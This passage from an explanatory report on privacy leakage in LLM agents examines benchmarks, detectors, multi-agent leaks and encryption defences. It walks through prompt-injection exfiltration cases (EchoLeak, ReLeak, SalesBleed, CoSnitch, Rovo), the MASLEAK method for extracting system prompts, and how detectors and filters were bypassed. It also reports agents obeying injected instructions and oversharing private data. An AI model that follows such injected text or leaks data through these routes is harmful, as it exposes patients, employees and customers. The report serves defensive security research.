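For GPT-5.2, which completed 96.67% of tasks, this gives 77.5%. An agent that refused everything would score zero. The average over the six models was 52.90%, and the best of three sets of added instructions raised it to 79.20%:

| Added instruction | Tasks completed | Overall leakage | Explicit | Implicit | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.05% | 62.11% | 30.95% | 49.33% | 52.90% |
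| Check each flow against contextual integrity | 91.61% | 56.28% | 23.39% | 44.44% | 56.80% |
| Review the draft from three viewpoints and rewrite if any objects | 96.05% | 38.50% | 17.22% | 27.61% | 74.12% |
| Use only essential tools and never combine sources | 85.50% | 25.11% | 16.83% | 11.00% | 79.20% |

The instruction with the best score also caused the largest drop in completed tasks, which would matter in a clinic. If Ana says she feels dizzy, a useful assistant connects this with the tablets in her record, but a ban on combining sources would prevent the connection her doctor most needs to see.

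### Whether a silent inference is a breach

About half of the overall leakage comes from cases where the reply revealed nothing and the model only answered "yes" to the follow-up question. Qiao and colleagues count these as privacy violations because the inference can remain in logs and the context, where other software might use it to profile the person.

However, their measurement does not show that the model made the inference while doing the task. The question states the conclusion, and the researchers built every case so that "yes" is the correct answer. A model that had not inferred a job interview during the task could still recognise, once asked, that the evidence points to one. Qiao and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, but it could also be too high for this reason.

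The answers are also unreliable in the other direction. In nearly 13% of cases, the reply revealed the private fact and the model then denied that anyone could fully infer it. This figure is overall leakage minus implicit leakage.

Even a real inference harms nobody just by occurring in the model's reasoning. Under contextual integrity, a breach requires information to flow to someone in violation of the setting's norms. Anyone who can read the agent's log can also read the four fragments and draw the same conclusion, although writing the conclusion down makes it easier to find. If the agent saves the conclusion to memory or passes it to another agent, that is internal exposure. It is reasonable to treat a silent inference as a risk to control, but not to count it together with a disclosure to the employee's manager.

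The figure for explicit leakage also needs careful interpretation, because none of the three conditions mentions a recipient. One of the researchers' examples is a reply that reveals a medical condition by advising the user to avoid alcohol. If only the user reads that advice, it is hard to see who has learned something they should not know. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that earlier research showed such inferences were possible but did not find out how users judge them.

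This choice of definition changes which defence looks best. If only explicit leakage counts, the averages in the table give a combined score of about 81% with no added instruction, 84% with the ban on combining sources and 89% with the three-viewpoint review. The review then scores highest because it prevents almost as many disclosures as the ban, and agents complete far more tasks with it.

Qiao and colleagues also added social cues to 100 cases, such as a note that the finance department would read the expense summary. Explicit leakage fell from about 25% to 13%, which suggests that models can disclose less when the reader is identified. But other cues were warnings that calendar entries might not reflect what happened. These weakened the evidence for the private conclusion, so part of the drop may be unrelated to discretion.

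The breach is clearer when an outsider combines the information. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines research agents that work with private documents but search the public web. Each query may look harmless, but an observer can learn what the documents contain from the whole series. An agent can also infer information about third parties. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tests whether agents can identify people from anonymised traces. Tests of access and disclosure do not directly measure this.

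### Why the defence belongs in the orchestration layer

The clinic could block many thefts at the tool gateway by allowing emails only to approved addresses. But if the list includes Ana's cardiologist, who should receive her record, the assistant could also send the cardiologist another patient's record. To prevent that, the software has to know which record the assistant read earlier in the task. The orchestration layer has that history and can stop the email before any data leaves.

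The orchestration layer is also the best place to limit inference, although this is harder. It can track when text from the calendar, the contacts and the search history reaches a report for the manager, and it could remove sources the report does not need, such as the search history, before the model reads them. A simple rule cannot recognise the private conclusion in the finished report, because that requires a judgement about meaning and about the reader.

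*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of agent privacy, found that existing defences provide the least coverage against leakage through combination and inference. Only information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go, addressed both. *MCPHunt* (2026) offers some early evidence for acting at the orchestration layer. It reports that five models passed data between MCP servers in violation of a policy at rates of 11.5% to 41.3%. A guard that tracked sensitive data at that layer lowered the rate, but the researchers tried it with only one model.

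### Detecting suspicious sequences

Another approach is to look for sequences that resemble known attacks. Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026), in *ChainWatch*, specify a monitor that would sit between an agent and its MCP servers and work as follows:

1. Convert each call into 20 numbers that describe the kind of action, how sensitive the arguments look, whether data moves between servers, the timing, and any signs of hidden instructions in the output.
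2. Use a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring unseen stages from visible events, to assign the call to one of six stages of an attack. These run from exploring the tools to exfiltration.
3. Apply five rules to the last ten calls. One rule blocks a call that sends out data which the agent read shortly before, if the read belongs to a late stage.

Narayan and colleagues present a design for ChainWatch but no working system. They trace five published attacks through the design on paper, using values they assigned themselves, and conclude that it would catch all five. This does not measure a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. One result also conflicts with the design's rules. The analysis reports a critical alert for an attack that redirects a user's WhatsApp messages, but the only rule that applies issues a warning for human review.

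False alarms are the main concern, because legitimate work often follows the same pattern as theft. Narayan and colleagues expect one rule to flag ordinary business tasks that use several services. At the clinic, a referral also involves reading a record and sending part of it out, so the blocking rule could stop referrals if the monitor assigned the lookup to a late stage.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a simpler detector that, in effect, flagged any session in which the agent retrieved a memory and then sent a message. It flagged 52% to 58% of harmless sessions in which the agent had memories to retrieve, which suggests that false alarms could be a serious problem. An agent that recalls a deadline and emails the team performs the same operations as one that steals a memory. Only the recipient differs, and the detector ignored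 recipients by design.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, found that attacked sessions were easier to detect from records of their tool calls when the detector could read the contents of the calls. With only the tool names, the length of the responses and a numerical code for the arguments, the detector had an AUC of 0.64. With the text of the arguments and responses, XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, reached 0.975 on the main test set. But the attacked sessions all came from one language model and the harmless ones from eight, so the detector may partly have recognised that model's style, as Zavrak acknowledges.

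### False alarms when attacks are rare

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) reviewed 11 evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. A clinic would expect a far smaller share, so a larger share of alarms would be false, as in the search for 100 patients in a list of 10,000 people. The table repeats that calculation with 2% of sessions under attack. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, has a language model judge whether each action serves the user's request. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The test sets cover hijacked agents in general, including attacks that do not steal data.

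| Detector | Test set | Attacks found | Harmless sessions flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak's XGBoost | RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 21% |
| Zavrak's XGBoost | ATBench | 64.3% | 27.4% | 5% |
| Statistical detector based on tools and behaviour | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 8% |
| AlignmentCheck | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32% |
| AlignmentCheck | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5% |

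In 1,000 sessions with 20 attacks, the statistical detector would raise about 203 alerts, of which only 15 would be for actual attacks. Someone at the clinic might be able to review 203 sessions, but if the software blocked them automatically, it would interrupt nearly a fifth of harmless sessions.

Raising the alert threshold does not always prevent false alarms. *DriftNet* (2026) examined 14 false alarms from another detector, which had assigned 12 of them a probability above 99%. Some came from ordinary browsing, such as opening an outside website and collecting its links. Others came from routine software maintenance that resembled what an intruder does after a break-in.

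Detectors can also fail when the clinic changes its tools. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools the statistical detector had learned, and the share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. Performance was even worse on a different test set, AgentDojo, where none of the detectors they trained on AgentDrift could rank attacked sessions better than chance. AlignmentCheck could still rank sessions, perhaps because it compares actions with the user's request instead of learning what attacks look like in one collection. Its false-alarm rate still varied greatly between the two sets, as the table shows.

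Zavrak's detector works only after a session ends, and Abbasi and colleagues also scored completed sessions, so their results provide little evidence about whether these detectors could stop a theft in progress. A detector that reads every argument and response also needs its own access to patient data. If it stores what it reads, the clinic has to protect another copy of Ana's diagnosis.

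## Experiments on messages between agents

When several agents share a task, one usually coordinates. It splits the request into parts, writes a message to the agent that will do each part, and combines the answers. At the clinic, the scheduling assistant coordinates and the billing agent works for it.

### Why private fields travel with the task

The coordinator has to explain the task to an agent that has not received the conversation, and it may not be able to predict which details that agent will need. Copying everything is the easy choice, because leaving out a needed detail could make the task fail, while including too many does no visible harm.

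Common software for building groups of agents does little to prevent this. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that messages in CrewAI carry the full context of the task, that MetaGPT shows each agent's messages to all the others, and that AutoGPT lets any step read anything in memory. The models may add to the problem, as *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) reports that language models leak more personal data to other agents than to people.

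### What AgentLeak measured

El Yagoubi and colleagues built the AgentLeak benchmark to record seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, shared memory, logs and saved files. They measured three of these at full scale. The 1,000 scenarios cover healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, with 250 each. A typical scenario has 29 sensitive fields, and domain experts judged that the task needs only three of them.

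Five models attempted every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. After the researchers removed 21 incomplete runs, 4,979 pairs remained. The table shows how often at least one disallowed field appeared:

| Channel | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | does not exist | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | does not exist | 46.7% |
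| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Two agents put less private data in the final output than a single agent did, but exposed more overall. Private data appeared in the output in 27.2% of two-agent runs and only in a message or the shared memory in another 41.7%, for a total of 68.9%. The researchers warn that the cleaner outputs may be partly due to the prompts, because the coordinator received a more structured task than the single agent did.

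Checking only final outputs misses violations in 41.7% of all runs, or about 61% of the runs that leaked. The abstract incorrectly describes the 41.7% as a share of violations.

Messages between agents leaked data more often than final outputs did on every model. The rates were 28.1% for messages and 3.3% for final outputs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 76.8% and 17.2% with GPT-4o, and 96.2% and 47.5% with Mistral Large. The rate was particularly high in healthcare, where messages contained disallowed data in 87.1% of runs. The gap between Claude and Mistral suggests that leakage depends heavily on the model, so newer models may leak less than the five tested, which all date from 2024.

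These figures do not show how much of a file leaked, because a run counts if it leaks even one disallowed field out of about 26. Most of the leakage is also internal exposure, which becomes theft only if someone reads the channel. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs with no attacker, 70.6% with a weak attacker and 66.3% with a strong one. El Yagoubi and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 80%, but this is hard to interpret because it counts any leak through any channel, and most runs leaked without an attack.

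### The shape of the network

How the agents in a larger group are connected affects how far private data spreads. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent a document containing invented personal details and made another agent the attacker. All the agents worked on a question that did not require those details, but the attacker asked for them as if it did. The attacker could exchange messages only with agents it was linked to. In early trials, an openly hostile attacker often met refusals.

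The researchers ran up to ten rounds of messages on 25 tasks with 104 private items in total. With six agents, the attacker obtained these shares of the items, averaged over different positions in the network:

| Network | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent linked to every other | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Central hub, with the outer agents in a ring | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
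| Central hub only | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Ring | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

On the first two models, the fully linked network leaked most and the chain least. On the GPT models, the leak rates were too low to rank the networks clearly, though the tree leaked most on GPT-4o-mini.

On Llama, the chain leaked less than the fully linked network mainly because most of its agents were far apart. When the agent with the document was at one end of the chain, an attacker in the next position obtained 21.8% of items, compared with 6.4% from three steps away and 1.3% from the far end. The average rate for neighbouring pairs in the chain was 25.0%, almost the same as in the fully linked network.

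The clinic's assistant is exposed because it is a hub. On Llama, the attacker obtained 26% to 31% of items when it or its target was the hub, but 12.8% when both were outer agents connected only through the hub. Direct links between neighbouring outer agents raised the 12.8% to 25.3%. The clinic should therefore avoid letting the billing agent talk directly to another outer agent, such as one that handles prescriptions, unless their work requires it.

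Limiting the length of conversations would help less, because most leaks happened in the first two or three rounds. Dates, times and places leaked most, while names leaked rarely and official identity numbers almost never. But the time and place of a clinic appointment can reveal why someone is going.

### Negotiating with something to hide

The clinic's agents all work for the clinic, but agents can also represent people with different interests. Suppose the assistant asks an insurer's agent to approve an urgent scan for Ana. The assistant's strongest argument is the reason the scan is urgent, which may also be the detail Ana most wants to keep private.

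In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of conflict with 200 simulated negotiations among three to seven agents. Every negotiation has a solution that would satisfy all the parties if they knew one another's private facts, but disclosing those facts carries a penalty. In one negotiation, an official needs a quick deal on renewable energy because of a data centre covered by a confidentiality agreement. His agent hints at the secret by mentioning a coming "mega project" and urgent pressures.

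The researchers ran each negotiation with and without instructions on what to keep private. The table shows the share of private facts that leaked, including hints:

| Model | No instructions | Instructions | Instructions, full disclosures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
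| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

Instructions reduced leakage by only 4 to 10 percentage points. Most of the leaks were hints, which are harder to judge than full disclosures. GPT-5 scored the conversations using questions that stated the facts being checked. As in the tests of inference within one agent, this may make the facts easier to detect in the evidence.

The agents were also poor negotiators. Without instructions, GPT-4 reached agreement in 13.5% of cases, Gemini in 7.9% and GPT-5 in 5.3%, while Claude and Llama never did. Juneja and colleagues also scored the last proposal by how many requirements it met, and found that scores tended to rise with leakage. They see this as a trade-off between privacy and success, but GPT-5 leaked least and generally had the highest scores, so a more capable model may improve on both.

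Longer contact with other agents may make disclosure more likely. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a month on a social network with thousands of agents. Across OpenAI models, the privacy violation rate was 45.3%, compared with 19.95% on an earlier test with single exchanges. The two tests differ in other ways too, so the social setting may not account for the whole increase. Agents were eight times as likely to disclose something sensitive after seeing another agent do so. Leakage remained above 37.8% even with explicit privacy instructions.

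### Harmless answers from separate agents

An agent can follow its own privacy rules and still help someone work out a secret. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) give the example of three agents with separate records. One matches customer numbers to names, another lists purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that a customer named John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, which suggests he is worried about his heart.

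This differs from inference within one agent because none of the three has all the pieces. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly argues that when agents work one after another, each can meet a strict limit on what its own output reveals while the sequence as a whole still leaks private information.

Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios, in some of which the combined answers revealed something sensitive and in others something harmless. They gave the questioning agent a correct plan of what to ask, so the results approximate the most that such an attacker could learn. They then compared several ways of deciding whether to answer:

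- In the basic version, each agent reasons step by step using only its own records.
- In the intent defence, each agent also estimates what the questioner already knows and wants to find out.
- In the voting defence, the agents pool their histories of questions and answers, and any one of them can block a reply.

In the table, the first figure is the share of sensitive cases in which the attacker failed, and the second is the share of harmless cases in which the questioner succeeded:

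| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Intent | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Voting | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

The basic version probably gave no protection on Qwen or Gemini. On Qwen, 31.1% of sensitive attempts failed, but so did 31.1% of harmless ones, as one would expect if the agents treated both alike and the questioner sometimes made mistakes. The two figures for Gemini also match. GPT-5 did distinguish between sensitive and harmless attempts.

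The intent defence stopped most attacks but also blocked more legitimate work, reducing success on harmless questions by 13 percentage points on Gemini. Voting avoided that loss. The best combination, voting on Gemini, still handled both the harmless and the sensitive question correctly in only 61.8% of matched pairs.

Voting works at the messaging layer because it lets agents see what other agents have already revealed. It also creates a shared history of those answers, where private data can also collect. The clinic would have to restrict access to that history and delete it when the task ends.

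### Stealing the design of the whole system

An outsider may want to copy the system's design instead of obtaining its patients' data. The design includes the developer's choice of agents, the instructions they receive and the way they are connected. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MASLEAK, an attack that recovers this design through the public interface.

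The attacker can write only to the first agent and read only what the last one produces. To extract information $\omega$ from an agent $a$ in the middle, three things have to happen:

$$P(\text{extract } \omega) = P(\text{request reaches } a) \times P(a \text{ reveals } \omega) \times P(\omega \text{ survives to the final output})$$

MASLEAK spreads somewhat like a computer worm, with each agent passing on both the request and the information collected so far. If each of the three steps works 80% of the time, the attack succeeds in about half of attempts. Attacks designed for single agents address only the middle step. Because models sometimes invent details, the attacker repeats the attack with different requests and keeps what the results have in common.

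Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 810 synthetic applications with three to six agents. On GPT-4o, the recovered text contained the exact system prompt in 72% of cases and the exact task instructions in 80%. The attack identified 57% of the tools, and the recovered network scored 0.90 for similarity to the real one, where 1 is identical. The 87% success rate given in the abstract for prompts and instructions appears to be an average similarity score, not the share of attempts that recovered the full text. An attack typically took fewer than ten queries.

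The attack did about as well on 20 applications built with the CrewAI and Coze platforms. These applications were less like commercial targets than the platform names suggest, because the researchers ran ten public CrewAI examples on their own machines and recruited doctoral students to build the other ten on Coze.

Chains were the easiest networks to copy. On GPT-4o, the average score across all kinds of information was 0.92 for chains and 0.70 for trees. Chains protected private data best in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, but there the attacker was a distant agent that had to persuade others to pass a secret along. In MASLEAK, the attacker's request enters at one end of the chain and passes through every agent to the other. A chain can therefore protect Ana's details from a compromised agent and still expose the developer's instructions to any user.

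Defences designed for single agents did little to stop the attacks. Wang and colleagues tried marking user text as data, repeating the original task after it, and warning the agents about manipulation. On GPT-4o-mini, these reduced exact recovery of system prompts from 62% to between 46% and 48%. Two detectors missed 82% and 72% of attacks. The clinic could use ordinary software to check that each message contains only the expected fields, which would leave little room for a request to pass from agent to agent. It should also keep secrets out of the prompts, as it should with a single agent.

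### Sending only what the recipient needs

In AgentLeak's tests of defences, an output filter reduced leakage in outputs from 48% to 1% but left internal leakage at 31%. A privacy instruction reduced internal leakage only to 29%.

El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a filter for the internal channels. It masked every field the recipient was not allowed to see, in both messages and memory writes. In 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Because the sample was small, the true drop in task success could be anywhere from about one to eight percentage points. Most of the failures occurred where agents had a legitimate need to share data.

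A stricter rule, which barred agents from sharing any sensitive data, reduced task success much more, to between 35% and 65% in 50 scenarios. For example, the billing agent cannot find Ana's invoice without knowing whose invoice to look for.

The useful version of this defence therefore depends on a list of fields for each recipient and task. The benchmark supplied the filter with the sensitive and permitted fields, an advantage a clinic would lack. In real messages, private details often appear in free text. In a breakdown of 226 leaks that AgentLeak detected, 184 were paraphrases, such as a statement that a patient was being treated for diabetes, so a filter that looks for exact values would miss many of them.

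*MNC* (2026) describes a protocol that attaches conditions to each disclosure, including its purpose, its recipient, how long the recipient may keep it, and whether it may go into logs, memory or further messages. The basic version used 23% fewer tokens than sharing the raw data, because the messages were shorter. But a version that delegated some of the work to a separate broker had 293 failures in later planning, compared with 102 for the basic version. The coordinator could not always use the limited answers it received. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) also proposes cleaning messages according to who will receive them.

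### Verifying the recipient and encrypting the data

Rules based on the recipient work only if the software can verify who the recipient is. Otherwise, any program could claim to be the billing agent and collect whatever that agent is allowed to see. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) suggests using certificates from a trusted identity provider, or credentials that require the holder to prove possession of a secret key. Software outside the model should check the recipient's identity, because a persuasive message could mislead the model. Authentication does not prevent an agent from oversharing with a legitimate recipient, and a hijacked agent still has valid credentials.

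AgentCrypt also encrypts the data itself. It uses identity-based encryption, in which a role such as "Ana's cardiologist" serves as the public key and only someone with that role receives the matching private key. The tool encrypts each record an agent fetches before the agent sees it. If the clinic's assistant confuses two patients with similar names and sends the wrong file, the recipient cannot open it. Agents that only relay a record never see its contents, which removes a major source of exposure within the pipeline.

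Some tasks require an agent to compute something from the data, and the answer can reveal more than it seems to. Suppose a patient asks for their next appointment if another patient has HIV, and for their own balance otherwise. They may see either answer, but which one arrives discloses the other patient's status. AgentCrypt lets the agent read the data in this case but encrypts its output. If $P(d)$ is the set of people who may see item $d$, then the people who may read a result computed from $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are

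$$P(d_1) \cap P(d_2) \cap \dots \cap P(d_m)$$

The patient is not among the people allowed to read the other person's record, so they cannot read the answer. The rule would also block harmless statistics, such as an average waiting time, so developers can approve looser rules for particular calculations.

If even the agent should not see the data, AgentCrypt can use fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted values without decrypting them. This suits sums, averages and rankings, but it would not let an ordinary language model read an encrypted referral letter and decide which doctor Ana needs.

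Karthikeyan and colleagues report that privacy held in all 914 test scenarios and that the agents completed the task correctly in 84% of them. They give no result for the same agents without encryption, so the 84% does not measure how much encryption lowers accuracy. The errors they describe include choosing the wrong database and confusing similar identifiers, which can happen with or without encryption. The total of 914 appears to count 144 ordinary scenarios four times, once for each type of error. In the other 338 scenarios, which cover attacks and more difficult exchanges, the agents were correct in about 63%.

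The privacy guarantee applies only to data that someone has labelled correctly in advance. If a label is missing, the system stops with an error, but a label that grants access too widely would expose the record. Labels are practical for a database column of diagnoses but much harder to apply to a conversation in which Ana mentions her counselling group while asking about Mondays.

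## Weaknesses and thefts reported in deployed agents

News stories about AI agents often use "attack" for both demonstrations and thefts. In a demonstration, security researchers find a weakness in a product, show that data could leak through it, and tell the vendor before they publish. In a theft, someone takes another person's data. A clinic choosing an assistant can learn from both, but a demonstration doesn't mean that any patient's data has leaked.

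Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, grades evidence on four levels. Level A covers attacks that researchers built and measured under controlled conditions. Level B covers weaknesses in real products, and level C covers confirmed malicious software, data losses or damage outside a laboratory. Level D covers claims not supported by any observation. By these definitions, experiments such as MEXTRA and ToolSiphon would be level A.

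### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, told Microsoft that a stranger could steal this information by sending one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the researchers' own account, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, match each step to the safeguard that failed. In outline, the attack went like this:

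1. The attacker emails an employee a message containing instructions that Copilot will follow. The message mentions many common workplace subjects, so that a question about any of them may retrieve it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot's search copies the email into the context along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts private information into the web address of an image in its answer.
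4. The employee's browser requests the image automatically. The request passes through one of Microsoft's own services and delivers the information to the attacker.

The employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image. Copilot could also omit the email from its cited sources, so the answer would not show the cause.

The attack could reach anything in the context, including the conversation so far, the messages and files that Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the user and the organisation. It could not reach files that Copilot had not retrieved, at least in the chain that Ravia describes. If a clinic receptionist asked Copilot to summarise Ana's referral, the referral would be in the context and the attacker could take it. Ravia reports that the email came up in answers to questions on various topics but gives no success rate.

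| Step | Safeguard that should have stopped it | Defence layer |
|---|---|---|
| The email enters the context | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | Context assembly |
| Copilot uses the email together with internal files | A boundary between outside and internal content | Context assembly |
| The answer contains an outside web address | Software that removes outside links | Infrastructure |
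| The browser loads the image | A list of sites that the page may contact | Infrastructure |

The researchers bypassed Microsoft's classifier, link removal and list of sites. Microsoft had no effective boundary between outside and internal content. Ravia considers this the central problem and calls it an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. In this case, a stranger with no access to the employee's files could send an email that directed a model with permission to open them.

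Microsoft started repairs by April 2025 and finished them on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that customers could have used earlier to prevent the theft.

Only part of the repair is public. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip some links and images from outside content, and report that Microsoft added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in certain situations. Both measures act at context assembly. Keeping outside messages away from the model restores the missing boundary, but it can make an assistant much less useful. For example, a clinic receives most of its referral letters from outside, and its assistant would have to ignore them.

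EchoLeak was less new than Reddy and Gujral suggest when they call it the first real-world exploit of its kind and say that people had largely regarded such attacks as theoretical. Willison's short post about Ravia's report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia presents it as new because the victim didn't have to click anything or point the assistant to a malicious page. "Exploit" here means a working method, not a theft. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, and Matsuoka places EchoLeak at level B.

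### Product weaknesses reported in 2026

Researchers found similar weaknesses in other products the following year. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* is about Atlassian's Rovo, an agent that works with a company's task tickets and internal documents. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports a weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce, which works with customer records. The security company Zenity named the weakness SalesBleed.

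TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* covers CoSnitch, which the company Varonis found in Copilot. Cato AI Labs, the team that had discovered EchoLeak under an earlier name, found ReLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Antipov (2026) gives the most detailed account, in Russian, in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email").

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four findings by separate teams within about ten days in July. Adversa AI lists their subjects as Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connectors to other services, poisoned memory and browser extensions. Claude for Chrome, which is included in the table, is Anthropic's assistant for operating a web browser. Manifold Security found that other browser extensions could make it act.

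| Weakness | How the attacker's input entered | Data within reach | How data could leave | What the user had to do | Fix and defence layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome (July) | Another extension started a preset task as if the user had asked for it | Gmail, the latest Google Doc, the calendar | The other extension already ran in the user's browser | Have that extension installed, and approve the task unless approval was switched off | Partial fix in May limited other extensions to preset tasks (tool gateway); still open in July |
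| Rovo (August) | An uploaded file or other outside content | Tickets, documents and connected services | A tool that opens web addresses, or an image in the answer | Make an ordinary request, after uploading the file in the main example | None when PromptArmor published |
| CoSnitch (August) | A link that opened Copilot and ran a prompt | Conversations, and any connected email, files and calendar | Copilot sent the data to an outside server | Click the link | Fix on Microsoft's servers in August; layer not public |
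| SalesBleed (September) | A public enquiry form | Company names, deal sizes and other customer records | A network lookup of a web address | Nothing beyond normal work | Repaired link removal in August (infrastructure) |
| ReLeak (December) | An unread email | Whatever the user had permission to see | An image, a generated file, or code that Copilot ran | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Patches for all three exits in September and November (infrastructure, judging by the flaws repaired) |

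Most of these reports come from companies that sell security products and so have a reason to stress the danger. Aim Labs ended its account of EchoLeak by recommending its own guardrails. However, Microsoft and Salesforce changed their products in response, which is good evidence that the weaknesses were real. For Rovo, the evidence is PromptArmor's own test, including server logs that contain the stolen tickets and documents.

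### How much the victim had to do

Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the victim does not have to click on anything the attacker supplies, though the victim usually still has to use the assistant. In ReLeak, the email did nothing until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question and the search retrieved the email. SalesBleed required even less user action, because an Agentforce agent processed new enquiries as part of its normal work.

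Attacks labelled zero-click can differ in whether the victim has to do anything. PromptArmor describes the Rovo attack as zero-click, although in its main example the victim finds a file and uploads it. The same hidden instructions could arrive in a support ticket, which would need no upload. A clinic that trains its staff not to upload files from strangers would still be exposed to the ticket version, because it can't stop strangers from writing to it.

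CoSnitch needed a click, as did SearchLeak, an earlier weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that one click exposed emails, meeting details, private files and login confirmation codes. The codes make this more serious than a leak of one conversation, since an attacker who obtained a code in time might get into other accounts.

With Claude for Chrome, the user's settings made a large difference. According to The Hacker News (2026), the default mode shows an approval box before the forged task can run. TechRadar gives the flaw a severity score of 7.7 in that mode and 9.6 if the user lets Claude act automatically. Figures cited by Zhao and colleagues suggest that many experienced users of agents switch approval off. Even with approval on, the forged task is one that Claude for Chrome really offers, so a busy user might accept it out of habit.

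Unlike the stranger who sends an email, this attacker needs code already running in the browser on Claude's website. The code does not hide instructions in something the agent reads, so a filter for injected text would not help. The assistant needs a reliable way to tell whether a command came from its user.

### Closing one exit at a time

The ReLeak demonstration shows how new features create new ways for data to leave. Since EchoLeak, Copilot had gained abilities that included writing files and running code. Antipov describes three routes, all starting from the same kind of email:

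- Copilot placed private information in the address of an image, and Microsoft's Bing servers passed it to an outside site.
- Copilot created an Office or PDF document, and Microsoft's servers sent the information out when they processed the file.
- Copilot ran code that sent the information directly to an outside server, although Microsoft's documentation promised that this environment had no network access.

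With generated documents, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. Someone who checked only Copilot's replies would have missed the leak. This protection belongs in the infrastructure layer because all three routes ended in an outbound connection from a browser or server.

Antipov notes that SearchLeak had already used a similar image route through Bing, though it required a click. Varonis published SearchLeak in June 2026, and Cato reported its findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. A fix that removed the click or the original entry point would not necessarily have closed the route.

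The fixes for SalesBleed and ReLeak appear to repair the exits through which data left. That stops the demonstrated thefts, but the agent may still obey a stranger's text and use any exit that remains. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the Cato researchers' view that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The researchers have a product to sell, but Copilot's history supports them, since its filters for injected instructions failed to stop EchoLeak in 2025 and failed again against all three ReLeak routes.

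Rovo's mistake was simpler. An administrator could turn off web search for the whole company, but Rovo kept the tool that opens search results, which the attack used. PromptArmor also found no protection against the agent opening an address it had composed. A tool gateway could require every address to match one that the user had supplied or a trusted service had returned. An address with ticket contents added would not match. The clinic should also check what a setting removes by switching the feature off and then trying to use the tool.

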